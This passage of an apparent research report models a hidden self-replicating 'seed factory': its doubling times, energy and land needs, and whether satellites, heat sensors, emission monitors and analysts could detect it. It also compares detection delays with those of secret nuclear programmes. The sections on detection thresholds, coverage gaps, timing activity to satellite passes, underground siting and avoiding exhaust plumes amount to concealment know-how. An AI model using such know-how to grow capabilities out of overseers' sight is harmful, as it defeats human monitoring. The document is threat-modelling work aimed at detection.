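These times assume that the world's machinery stays at 13 Gt. If it keeps doubling every 17 years, the slowest factory is delayed most: a one-tonne seed that doubles every two years would need about 76 years to catch up instead of 67. The target may also be smaller than 13 Gt, because that figure includes some short-lived products. Two papers using the same database give lower figures for machinery alone. *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* (Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, 2025) gives 5 Gt in 2016, and *The carbon footprint of machine tools and metal working machinery*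 (Hertwich and Jiang, 2025) gives 6 Gt. With either figure, the seed would catch up a little over one doubling sooner.

A one-tonne seed that doubles every year would reach a thousandth of the world's machinery in its 24th year and match all of it ten doublings later, in its 34th. That thousandth is 13 million tonnes, the weight of 1,300 Eiffel Towers.

### Doubling times that shorten

A factory would presumably get better at making machines as it grew. If each machine took half the resources to build, the same stock of machines could build twice as many new ones, and the growth rate would double.

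Economists describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright first described the pattern in aircraft production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses a rate of 20% for Wright's aircraft. At that rate, cost halves after 3.1 doublings, because 0.8^3.1 is about 0.5.

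Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy data for robots, so their note for Forethought collects estimates from other industries. Hardware industries had to double production 1 to 2.5 times to halve their costs, chemical industries 1 to 10 times and energy industries 2 to 10 times. The figure for the whole economy is three doublings, but of research spending rather than output. Computer chips took only 0.2 doublings, which they treat as an outlier. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

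Suppose a one-tonne seed takes a year to double at first, halves that time after every five doublings, and stops improving at five weeks.

1. The first five doublings take five years and bring it to 32 tonnes.
2. The next five take two and a half years and bring it to about 1,000 tonnes.
3. Five more take 15 months and bring it to 33,000 tonnes.
4. Another five take seven and a half months and bring it to a million tonnes.
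5. The last 13.6 doublings, at five weeks each, take 16 months.

The total is about 10.7 years, less than a third of the time it would take if the factory doubled once a year. Nearly half of those 10.7 years pass before the factory weighs 32 tonnes.

The result depends heavily on how fast the factory learns.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years to 13 Gt from 1 tonne | From 10,000 tonnes |
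|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 18 | 15 |
| No learning | 34 | 20 |

Learning also makes the size of the seed matter much less. Without learning, starting at 10,000 tonnes instead of one tonne saves 13 years. If the doubling time halves every five doublings, the larger start saves only 16 months, because both factories go through the same slow early doublings.

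The doubling time needs a lower limit, because learning curves give absurd answers when extended far enough. When Davidson and Hadshar extend theirs to the largest number of robots the Earth could power, the doubling time falls to a few days on their conservative assumptions and to less than a second on their aggressive ones. They take a more sensible limit from rats, which double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions.

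Removing the five-week minimum doubling time would hardly affect the worked case, which would still take 9.9 years. Today's energy sources keep the doubling time at eight months or more, and with that minimum the factory would need 24 years.

### Would a hidden factory learn that fast?

The factory's own production probably wouldn't teach engineers much at first, though this depends on whose output counts as experience. If the whole world's output counts and the factory builds ordinary lathes and motors, another 32 tonnes would add almost nothing to what engineers have learned from making billions of tonnes of similar machines. The factory's output would start to matter only in the last few doublings, when it became comparable with everyone else's.

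A completely new kind of machine has no such history, so its first few doublings of experience take only a few units. But the standard curve may not apply to seed factories yet, because nobody has sold one. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that the curve is valid only for technologies already on the market, and that costs may even rise before a technology gets there.

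It is also hard to tell whether production causes the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that an industry's cumulative output usually follows a fairly smooth exponential. When it does, predicting costs from output gives similar results to predicting them from time. Suppose an industry grew by 25% a year and halved its costs every nine years. Its output doubled about three times in those nine years, so its learning curve shows costs halving every three doublings. If the real cause was nine years of progress in materials and software elsewhere, a factory that doubled every year would double nine times before its costs halved.

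Some past savings may also have come from research, and fitting a learning curve to past costs wrongly attributes those savings to production. Savings from research could help a hidden factory, because AI could do much of its research in an ordinary data centre and copy improvements that other companies publish. But its rivals could read the same publications, and new machines would still need physical tests. A 32-tonne factory can't run many of those tests at once without slowing its growth.

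Davidson and Hadshar add that robots might improve quickly while factories or infrastructure did not, and whatever improved more slowly would then hold back the rest. For a secret programme, a steady doubling time of one year seems a better central assumption than the 10.7-year case, which is more useful as a fast scenario.

### From tonnes to megawatts

A factory growing at rate g adds g × m tonnes of machinery a year, where m is its present mass. If each new tonne takes energy e to make, the factory's average power use is

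P ≈ e × g × m.

If e is 50 gigajoules (GJ, or billions of joules) per tonne, annual doubling (g = 0.69) requires 50 × 0.69 = 35 GJ a year for every tonne of existing machinery. Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is 1.1 kilowatts. Doubling every five weeks (g = 7.2) requires about 11 kilowatts per tonne.

At equal size, then, faster growth is easier to see, but it can still leave observers less time before parity. Suppose outsiders would notice any site that used 110 megawatts. A factory that doubles every year reaches that level at 100,000 tonnes, with 17 doublings, and so 17 years, left before parity. One that doubles every five weeks reaches it at about 10,000 tonnes, with 20 doublings left, but completes them in under two years.

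The figure of 50 GJ per tonne comes from farm machinery, which researchers have studied more closely than most equipment. *Energy Demand and Greenhouse Gases Emissions* (Mantoam, Romanelli and colleagues, 2017) adds up the energy needed to produce the materials in a 5.6-tonne coffee harvester, which comes to 48.9 GJ per tonne. The paper quotes much higher figures for other machines, including more than 200 GJ per tonne for sugarcane harvesters, but these cover the machine's whole life. Repair and maintenance accounted for nearly three-quarters of the energy for a sugarcane harvester. Building one took about 55 GJ per tonne, close to the figure for coffee harvesters.

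For the coffee harvester, Mantoam and colleagues assume that carbon steel takes 51.5 GJ per tonne to make, but steelmakers now average roughly 20. Using 20 would lower the total to 29 GJ. Their estimate also leaves out the electricity and gas used in assembly, and it counts only the material that ends up in the machine. Hertwich and colleagues report that materials cause 57% of the emissions from producing machinery. If energy divides the same way, 29 GJ for materials implies about 50 GJ in all, so adding the omitted energy roughly offsets the lower figure for steel.

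Wasted metal could raise the figure. Hertwich and Jiang cite a study in which manufacturers of metal parts cut away or spilled 40 to 60% of the metal. A factory can remelt its scrap, but that takes energy too.

Arias-Castillo and Viere combined 86 assessments of industrial equipment in *The life cycle climate impacts of industry-specific machinery technologies* (2026). Median emissions from making a kilogram of machine ranged from 2.8 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent for metal-forming machinery to 13.7 kg for a special-purpose group that includes industrial robots. The coffee harvester came to 3.6 kg. If energy use rose in proportion to emissions, the range would be about 40 to 190 GJ per tonne. This conversion is crude because emissions also depend on how clean the electricity is.

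| Doubling time | Kilowatts per tonne if e = 25 GJ | 50 GJ | 100 GJ | 190 GJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| 5 weeks | 5.7 | 11 | 23 | 44 |

The simple formula leaves out wear and the delay before new machines start work, both of which raise power use. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, the factory has to replace it as well as grow, which raises the power needed from 1.1 kilowatts per tonne to about 1.3. If new machines start work half a year after the factory spends the energy on them, the factory is always building for a stock 1.4 times its present size. Together these bring the figure to 1.8 kilowatts per tonne.

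The Autofac's design suggests that very fast factories could need far more power than the formula estimates. It would use 60 kilowatts per tonne, more than five times the formula's estimate for five-week doubling, even without a steel mill. Some of the gap may come from assuming that its power draw is steady.

### Checking against the whole world

Humanity uses about 19 terawatts of energy in total. Divided by 13 Gt of machinery, that is 1.5 kilowatts per tonne, or 3.8 with the narrower figure of 5 Gt. The formula gives a similar figure for annual doubling, 1.1 kilowatts per tonne, so machines would not have to handle energy at an unprecedented rate.

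The check is loose because most of the world's energy goes into heating homes, moving vehicles and making consumer goods, whereas a seed factory would put all of its energy into making more of itself. At 13 Gt, it would use about 14 terawatts, three-quarters of what humanity uses now.

A better check on e uses only the machines the world makes each year. According to Hertwich and colleagues, making machinery takes about 400 million tonnes of metal a year and causes 5% of greenhouse gas emissions. If it also takes 5% of the world's energy, or just under a terawatt, that is about 75 GJ per tonne of metal. Jiang and colleagues, who also count vehicles and furniture, report 700 million tonnes of metal and 9% of carbon emissions, and the same assumption gives 77 GJ per tonne. The studies share data and two authors, so they don't confirm each other independently, but their agreement does suggest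 that 50 GJ is more likely to be too low than too high.

### What each size would look like

A growing factory would also need land for its solar panels. A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels that convert a fifth of this produce 40 watts per square metre. If they cover a quarter of the land, the solar farm averages 10 watts per square metre of ground, so each tonne of machinery that doubles every year needs 110 square metres of land.

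Jiang and colleagues estimate that the world extracted 91.8 Gt of raw materials, including ore, fuel and minerals such as gravel, to build its 2019 stock of machinery. They estimate that this used 7.3 Gt of metal, which works out to 12.6 tonnes of raw material per tonne of metal. If each tonne of machinery takes about a tonne of metal to make, an industry that doubles annually would extract 12.6 × 0.69 = 8.7 times its own mass each year. Metal lost in production would raise that figure.

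| Machinery | Doublings from 1 tonne | Average power | Land for solar (km²) | Raw material per year | 25-tonne lorry loads a day | Power compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 10.0 | 1.1 MW | 0.11 | 8,700 tonnes | 1 | A large hospital |
| 100,000 tonnes | 16.6 | 110 MW | 11 | 870,000 tonnes | 95 | A large data centre |
| 1 million tonnes | 19.9 | 1.1 GW | 110 | 8.7 million tonnes | 950 | A large nuclear reactor |
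| 1 Gt | 29.9 | 1.1 TW | 110,000 | 8.7 Gt | 950,000 | All of China's electricity use |

All these figures except the number of doublings are proportional to the growth rate. Compared with their values for a one-year doubling time, they are half as large for two years, twice as large for six months and about ten times as large for five weeks.

At 1,000 tonnes, the factory would be an unremarkable industrial site with one lorry a day and about 15 football pitches of solar panels. At 100,000 tonnes, it would weigh as much as a large aircraft carrier. Many mines and smelters are that big, but few double in size within a year.

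A million-tonne factory would be harder to pass off as ordinary. Its solar farm would be slightly larger than the city of Paris. A nuclear reactor would need much less land, but the owner would have to add a second within a year, two more the following year and four the year after. At 13 million tonnes, still a thousandth of world industry, the factory would use 14 gigawatts, more than the average output of the Three Gorges Dam.

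At 1 Gt, the industry would have nearly as much machinery as the United States, and its solar farms would cover an area the size of Bulgaria. It would extract 8.7 Gt of material a year, about as much as the 8.8 Gt that Jiang and colleagues estimate the world extracted in 2019 to make all its new machinery.

Solar panels would also make up much of the factory's weight. An ordinary glass panel weighs about 11 kg per square metre, so each tonne of a factory that doubles annually would include 300 kg of panels, before counting frames and batteries. With five-week doubling, each tonne of factory would need about three tonnes of panels, which is impossible because the panels are part of that tonne. A factory that fast would need much lighter panels or a different source of power.

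The owner has more control over freight than over power. The lorry loads in the table are calculated as if all raw material arrives by road, but a factory built on top of its ore would move most of it within the site. A million-tonne factory with 96% closure and local sources for everything but the imported parts would bring in about 28,000 tonnes of parts a year, or three lorry loads a day instead of 950. This is optimistic, because few places have iron, copper and all the other necessary metals close together.

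A design with fewer scarce metals would also reduce the amount of mining. Producing a tonne of copper can require 200 tonnes of rock. At that ratio, a machine that is 5% copper needs ten tonnes of rock per tonne of machine for its copper alone. Iron ore is much richer, so a factory made almost entirely of steel might need only about three tonnes of raw material per tonne of machinery.

A factory that digs its raw material on site doesn't need lorries to deliver it, but it still has to deal with the waste. At the average ratio, a million-tonne factory would turn 8.7 million tonnes of raw material into 0.7 million tonnes of machines each year. Some of the remaining 8 million tonnes would be burnt as fuel and leave through the chimney. The rest could form a heap of up to 4 million cubic metres, about one and a half times the volume of the Great Pyramid, and the following year's heap would be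 twice as large.

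## What satellites can see: light, heat and emissions

A waste heap bigger than the Great Pyramid would show up in any clear satellite photograph, and so would a far smaller factory. The 1,000-tonne factory in the last table has 11 hectares of solar panels, which would cover about 1,100 pixels in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The satellites photograph most of the world's land every five days, so pictures of a seed factory would exist almost from the start. Someone would still have to look at the right picture and understand what it showed.

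### Photographs and radar

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, much like an ordinary camera. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that in 2024 the company Planet had more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photographed the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. Another 21 Planet satellites had half-metre resolution and could photograph a chosen site about six times a day.

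An analyst can use Sentinel-2 images, which have ten-metre pixels, to follow land clearance, new roads and the outlines of large buildings. Recognising equipment requires finer images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify substations, generators and cooling units at a data centre, and less than 30 centimetres for the small fans on some chillers. Satellite photographs can't show the inside of a finished building, but those taken during construction may reveal the floor plan.

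Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one picture of all the world's land outside Antarctica would cost about $2 billion. Private analysts therefore tend to search with coarse, free images and buy detailed ones only of places they already suspect. Governments with their own satellites are less limited in this way.

Clouds block both reflected sunlight and heat from reaching satellites. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) discarded eight of 60 daytime scenes of the New York area from 2022 because less than a tenth of the area was usable in each. But few places stay cloudy all year, and the sunny places that best suit a solar-powered factory are also the easiest to photograph.

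Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Europe's free Sentinel-1 images show details of about 20 metres, and the best commercial images show details smaller than half a metre. Steel frames and other metal structures stand out, but a working furnace looks much the same as a cold one. Radar images are also harder to interpret than photographs.

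### Lights at night

The VIIRS instruments on American weather satellites record faint light at about half past one every night, with pixels about 750 metres across. Economists use this data to estimate output in places with poor statistics.

Night lights would be a weak measure of an automated factory's output. Robots can work in the dark or in windowless buildings, and a site that doubles its machinery inside the same lit yard gives off no more light. Night lights would mainly help to detect a new site whose owner was careless about lighting. One pixel from the VIIRS satellite sensor covers about 56 hectares, but in an empty desert even a few floodlights would make that pixel brighter than its neighbours.

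### Furnaces at night

VIIRS can also detect hot objects. It has infrared channels for daytime pictures, and at night these record almost nothing unless something in the pixel is glowing. Elvidge (2025) describes how a system called Nightfire turns the glow into a measurement:

1. It compares the brightness at several wavelengths. Hotter objects glow at shorter wavelengths, so the comparison gives the temperature.
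2. The total brightness at that temperature gives the area of the hot surface.
3. The temperature and area together give the heat it radiates, in megawatts.

A square metre of steel at 1,500 °C radiates just over half a megawatt, so a satellite may detect a small opening in a furnace. *VIIRS Nightfire*, from the Earth Observation Group that runs the system, reports activity records for more than 20,000 industrial heat sources, dating back to 2012 and updated weekly.

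Nightfire detects gas flares and steelworks well but becomes unreliable below about 230 °C. It would therefore miss most machine shops, assembly halls and data centres, and perhaps a furnace under a good roof.

### How much would 100 megawatts warm the ground?

Almost all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. If a factory gives off 100 megawatts (MW) over one square kilometre, that is 100 watts per square metre. A warmer surface also loses heat faster. In a light breeze, it loses at least another 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, according to a blog post by Masley. If all the heat went into the ground, the surface would therefore warm by

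100/15 to 100/10, or about 7 to 10 °C.

The same heat spread over 100 square kilometres is one watt per square metre and causes at most 0.1 °C of warming. Variations in soil, moisture and shade cause much larger temperature differences, so no satellite could distinguish the warming from them.

The 7 to 10 °C figure is an upper limit, because chimneys and cooling fans send most of the heat into air that rises and blows away. Masley guesses that 2 to 5% of a data centre's heat reaches the ground nearby during the day. In that case, the square kilometre would warm by only 0.1 to 0.5 °C. Satellites are more likely to detect the hot roofs, vents and cooling equipment than the warmed ground around them.

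Surface temperatures are also easy to misread. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, compared temperatures before and after data centres opened, using a list of 8,472 sites outside dense cities. They found that the surface warmed by 2 °C on average, and by 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away, and attributed the warming to waste heat.

Uptime Institute (2026) points out that most of the sites used only about 10 to 20 MW. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres covers 64 square kilometres. Keeping that area 1 °C warmer would take at least 640 MW, even if every watt went into the ground, so waste heat can't be the main cause of the warming.

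Masley attributes the warming to sunlit roofs and car parks, which are at least 20 °C warmer than grass. The temperature data had pixels 500 metres across, and covering a tenth of a pixel with buildings and paving would raise its average by 2 °C. This explanation seems right, although Masley can't explain why the temperature jumped when the data centres opened instead of rising during construction. A warm patch in a daytime image may therefore indicate only a new building.

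### Finding factories by their heat

The American Landsat satellites measure surface temperature with pixels 100 metres across. Each passes over a given site every 16 days, and the two now in use together cover it every eight. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has pixels of about 70 metres and passes at varying times of day, but it doesn't cover the far north or south.

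*Research on Identification Methods of Industrial Heat Source Integrating Thermal Anomaly Features* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Landsat could find factories in Tangshan, a Chinese steelmaking city. It used 124 cloud-free scenes from 2020 to 2023.

1. In each scene, they marked unusually warm pixels that were more than 2 °C warmer than the average of the surrounding two kilometres or so.
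2. They discarded warm spots outside built-up land and those with no lights at night.
3. They grouped the spots that recurred in the same place during a year.
4. A statistical model then judged whether each group was industrial.

The results overlapped by 82% with an existing list of mostly large plants, and they also included many smaller, cooler factories. When Liu and colleagues checked their detections against high-resolution photographs, 81 to 90% were correct, depending on the year. (They print 94% for 2020, but their own counts give 90%.)

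The method's second step would filter out a hidden factory in a dark, remote valley, because it relies on factories being lit and standing on built-up land. Without that step, the method would have to rule out many more fires, hot springs and patches of bare rock.

A factory would have to give off 4 to 15 MW of heat to pass the 2 °C test, if 2 to 5% of that heat goes into the ground. By Masley's rule, it takes 0.2 to 0.3 MW going into the ground to warm a 10,000-square-metre Landsat pixel by 2 °C. Exposed hot surfaces need much less heat. About 50 square metres at 230 °C would also raise the pixel's apparent temperature by 2 °C.

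Smaller pixels help more than better detectors in spotting a warm building. The detectors on the Chinese satellite SDGSAT-1, Landsat and NASA's older MODIS instrument have nearly the same sensitivity, about 0.04 to 0.05 °C, but their pixels differ in size. A roof 30 metres square that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings fills a whole SDGSAT-1 pixel, so the full 10 °C shows up. In a Landsat pixel, the roof takes up 9% of the area and raises the average by 0.9 °C. In a one-kilometre MODIS pixel, the rise is 0.009 °C, which is less than MODIS can measure.

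*The Potential of Using SDGSAT-1 TIS Data to Identify Industrial Heat Sources* (2024) combined night-time heat images from SDGSAT-1 with Landsat photographs of the region around Beijing and Tianjin. It found two to six times as many industrial heat sources as earlier lists based on VIIRS. The sources it found included 53 thermal power plants that nobody had previously detected from their heat. SDGSAT-1 returns only every 11 days, but that hardly matters for an industrial site that runs all year.

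Commercial satellites can now take much sharper thermal images. The British company SatVu's HotSat-2 has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres and began commercial service in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). At that resolution, an analyst may be able to tell which buildings are running. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reported that images released in May showed India's Jamnagar refinery working below capacity. Bernstein's *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* had already used coarser images to study an American uranium enrichment plant.

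### Solar power trades heat for land

A 100 MW factory that burns fuel adds at least 100 MW of heat to its surroundings. One that runs on its own solar panels uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so converting it to electricity first adds no heat to the site as a whole.

The panels may still add some heat because they are darker than the ground beneath them. On the earlier assumptions, the factory needs 10 square kilometres of land, with panels covering a quarter of it. If pale sand reflects 35% of sunlight and the panels reflect 8%, the panels absorb an extra 135 MW. Spread over the whole site, this warms the surface by about 1 °C. On darker soil that reflects 20%, the warming is about half a degree.

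Solar power does less to hide the factory buildings, because the electricity still turns into 100 MW of heat inside them. A satellite with coarse pixels might miss this heat, but HotSat-2 could detect it as easily as if the power came from a gas plant.

The land is much harder to hide. A 100,000-tonne factory that doubles every year adds 11 square kilometres of solar farm in the following year, or about three hectares a day. That means 15 hectares would change between one Sentinel-2 visit and the next. A nuclear reactor or gas plant would take far less space, but the reactor would need to get rid of its heat, and the gas plant would need a fuel supply and would give off exhaust.

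### Exhaust gases

Burning fuel in air produces nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs sunlight at particular wavelengths, so satellites can measure how much of it lies between them and the ground. The European instrument TROPOMI maps it worldwide every day with pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 kilometres. NASA's TEMPO covers only North America but measures hourly, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

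In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO to study the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre that draws nearly a gigawatt. A single hourly image is too noisy to show the plume reliably, so they took two weeks of cloud-free images, rotated each one to align the wind direction, and averaged them. They then subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived.

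Gauld and colleagues checked the method on seven power plants that have monitors in their chimneys. The satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so the team corrected for this.

The turbines started up in late 2025, and the first plume appeared in December, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February, emissions averaged 870 kg an hour, about 19 times the rate the operator's permit implies for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Most of the turbines on site lacked those controls.

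A plant that met the permit would emit 47 kg an hour, which the method could not detect. At the paper's estimated emissions per unit of capacity, 530 kg an hour corresponds to about 570 MW of uncontrolled turbines. An owner who fitted good catalysts could run a much larger plant without a visible plume, and one who used solar or nuclear power would emit almost no nitrogen oxides. Gauld and colleagues also knew where to look and when the turbines had arrived.

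Carbon dioxide is harder to detect because there is so much of it in the air already. Even the plume of a large coal power station adds about 1% or less to the amount above a pixel several kilometres wide. Satellites can measure emissions from some of the largest stations when passing almost directly overhead on a clear day.

Methane is more useful for finding a factory's fuel supply than for finding the factory itself. The best commercial instruments can detect leaks of about 100 kg an hour. A 100 MW gas plant burns around 18 tonnes of gas an hour, so a single leak of 0.6% of that flow could reveal the well or pipeline that feeds it.

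Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual plants, often works from indirect signs. For many power stations, its software estimates output from the steam above cooling towers and chimneys. It starts from lists of known stations, which would not include a secret one.

### Tracking AI data centres

AI data centres are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from orbit. They are large and built quickly, and rival companies and governments want to know about them. A big one uses about as much power as the 100,000-tonne factory.

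The research organisation Epoch AI tracks data centres with satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* explains how an analyst estimates a site's power from an image. The analyst first checks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The number and size of the cooling fans then indicate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power it can use.

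At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects a typical estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power in 80% of cases.

The method can go badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside.

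It also works in China, where permits and company statements are harder to get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia supplies 170 MW to its computers. In Epoch AI's *satellite explorer*, an analyst concludes that one building there is running, based partly on coloured smears on its cooling fans. The smears appear when the blades move while the camera takes the picture.

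Finding the sites is much harder than measuring them. Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. When reporters wrote that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They needed the name of the county and an example of what to look for.

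In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Coverage is incomplete partly because Epoch AI chose to concentrate on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the rest isn't necessarily invisible. But Epoch AI also says it misses many sites below 100 MW, and most of their owners aren't trying to hide them.

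### Looking and understanding

The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates shows that analysts can have an image of a site without knowing what is being built there. A photograph from May 2024 shows storage units and two fenced construction yards, but the company didn't announce the project until October. Before then, an analyst would have seen an ordinary building site. Once analysts knew what it was, they could use images to catch the company exaggerating its progress. It reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, when images showed unfinished foundations.

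Visible equipment can go unnoticed because nobody looks. In April 2025 the first Colossus data centre in Memphis had 35 gas turbines, but the company had permits for only 15. Somebody found the extra turbines by commissioning a flight over the site. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite image could also have revealed them, but someone would have had to buy one and count the turbines.

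A seed factory would be harder to recognise than a data centre because nobody has ever seen one. Its diggers, furnaces and solar panels might make it look like a mine with its own smelter. The best clue may be that the site grows every year without car parks, workers' housing or shipments of metal, though an owner could fake some of these.

Software could do much of the searching. *An Approach to Large-Scale Cement Plant Detection Using Multisource Remote Sensing Imagery* describes a program that finds cement plants in photographs, then uses heat images from SDGSAT-1 to check whether they are running. Cement plants suit this approach because they look alike and a program can learn from many examples. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centres still mostly conceptual, and a program searching for a seed factory would have no examples to train on.

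A program could search for unusual heat or growth. NASA (2025) has added a layer to its fire map that marks places with fixed heat sources, based on detections in 2023. A hot spot that keeps appearing outside those places may be a new factory.

A secret seed factory would be hard to pick out by its heat because there are so many ordinary factories. In Tangshan, Liu and colleagues' method produced 1,065 detections in 2023, of which 886 were real industrial heat sources and 179 were errors. China is about 700 times as large as Tangshan. If the whole country had a tenth of the city's density of heat sources, the same method would produce about 62,000 real detections and 12,500 errors. Nearly all of the 62,000 would also be false alarms for someone looking for a secret seed factory.

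Looking for repeated doubling would narrow the search. Suppose 1% of ordinary sites double in size in a given year, and 30% of those that double do so again the next year. Out of 62,000 sites, 620 would double in the first year, 186 of those would double again in the second, and 56 would double a third time. Analysts could examine 56 sites closely, but the seed factory would have grown eightfold by then.

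The AI boom makes this test less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Fast growth and enormous power use would have looked very strange a decade ago, but today observers might assume they came from another data centre.

### Gaps in cover and access

Some kinds of image depend on very few satellites. SatVu's thermal satellite HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and the company had no replacement in orbit until March 2026. A factory owner who knew about such a gap could start up the hottest equipment during it. Gaps are less likely with the free optical and radar satellites because several are usually working at once.

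Governments can also restrict commercial images. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images supplied through an American government programme. A state with a secret factory might press its own satellite companies to withhold images, but it could not easily stop foreign companies from releasing theirs. Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in two years, and many countries can now buy or build their own.

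The factory's owners can predict when most satellites will pass and keep vehicles indoors at those times, but this would do little to hide a solar farm or a waste heap. Moving the factory underground would hide much more.

### Approximate thresholds

The thresholds below assume that an analyst is already examining the site in clear weather. Except for the nitrogen dioxide figure, they are rough estimates based on pixel sizes and the calculations above, and few have been tested directly. For a factory that doubles every year, 1 MW corresponds to about 900 tonnes of machinery, and a hectare of solar farm to about 90 tonnes.

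Without a tip-off, observers would probably recognise only a much larger factory. Judging by data centres, the threshold is something like 100 MW, or 90,000 tonnes, which leaves about 17 doublings before the factory matches the world's machinery. An intelligence agency might recognise a factory several times smaller, while a well-disguised one might grow to ten times the threshold before anyone understood what it was.

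| Sensor | Pixel size and return time | Smallest detectable site or source | Could be wrong by a factor of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m, 5 days | 1 hectare of cleared land or panels | 3 | Cloud; too coarse to identify equipment |
| Daily optical (Planet) | 4 m, 1 day | 0.2 hectares | 3 | Cloud |
| Fine optical | 0.3–0.5 m, up to several times a day | 0.01 hectares | 3 | Cost; someone must choose the site |
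| Free radar (Sentinel-1) | About 20 m, 6–12 days | 2 hectares of new structures | 5 | Hard to interpret; no heat |
| Night lights (VIIRS) | 750 m, nightly | 0.01 MW of outdoor lighting in a dark area | 10 | Robots can work in the dark |
| Hot surfaces (Nightfire) | 750 m, nightly | 1 MW radiated from surfaces above 230 °C | 5 | Covered furnaces and cooler factories |
| Surface temperature (Landsat, ECOSTRESS) | 70–100 m, every few days to 16 days | 10 MW of waste heat | 5 | Cloud; sun-warmed roofs |
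| Fine thermal (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m, on request | 1 MW of waste heat | 10 | Few satellites |
| Nitrogen dioxide (TEMPO) | 2 × 4.5 km, hourly in daylight | 500 MW of gas turbines without pollution controls | 2 | Catalysts, solar and nuclear power |
| Carbon dioxide | Varies, with infrequent passes | 1,000 MW of coal power | 3 | High background level; solar and nuclear power |

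## How long secret weapons programmes stayed secret

Satellite detection thresholds mostly assume that an analyst already has a reason to examine a site. Past cases can partly show how long a site can go before anyone has such a reason. The best evidence comes from states that built nuclear and missile plants in secret, because they had to hide large industrial projects from rivals that had strong motives to search and spies, aircraft or satellites to search with.

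| Site | Construction began | Other governments knew | The public knew | Size at the time | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | Late 1942 | By mid-1943 (Soviet Union) | August 1945 | Nearly 129,000 workers at its peak | Spies |
| Dimona reactor, Israel | Early 1958 | Late 1960 | December 1960 | One unfinished reactor | Spy-plane photographs, then reports from visitors |
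| Tarmiya uranium plant, Iraq | About 1987 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | Eight large separators running | A defector and inspectors, after Iraq lost a war |
| Natanz uranium plant, Iran | About 2000 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, still empty | An exiled opposition group |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | Building noticed after 2005, recognised in spring 2007 | September 2007 to April 2008 | One reactor, nearly finished | Photographs from inside |
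| Fordow uranium plant, Iran | Between 2002 and 2007 | By early 2009 | September 2009 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges, none running | Western intelligence, mostly by undisclosed means |
| Yongbyon uranium plant, North Korea | After April 2009 | Unclear | November 2010 | About 2,000 centrifuges | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
| Kangson, a suspected uranium plant, North Korea | About 2002 | By about 2008 | 2018 | One large hall, contents unknown | Leaks from American officials, then satellite images |
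| Yumen missile silos, China | Early 2020 | Unclear | June 2021 | About 120 silos | Commercial satellite images |

The median delay between the start of construction and public exposure was about three years. Other governments took from less than a year to about seven years to find out, although intelligence agencies rarely publish when they learn of such projects and may have known earlier.

A 10,000-tonne seed factory that doubled every year would weigh 80,000 tonnes after three years and still be 17 doublings short of the world's machinery. One that doubled every five weeks would reach that total in less than two years, so a typical delay in detection would be too long to catch it before then.

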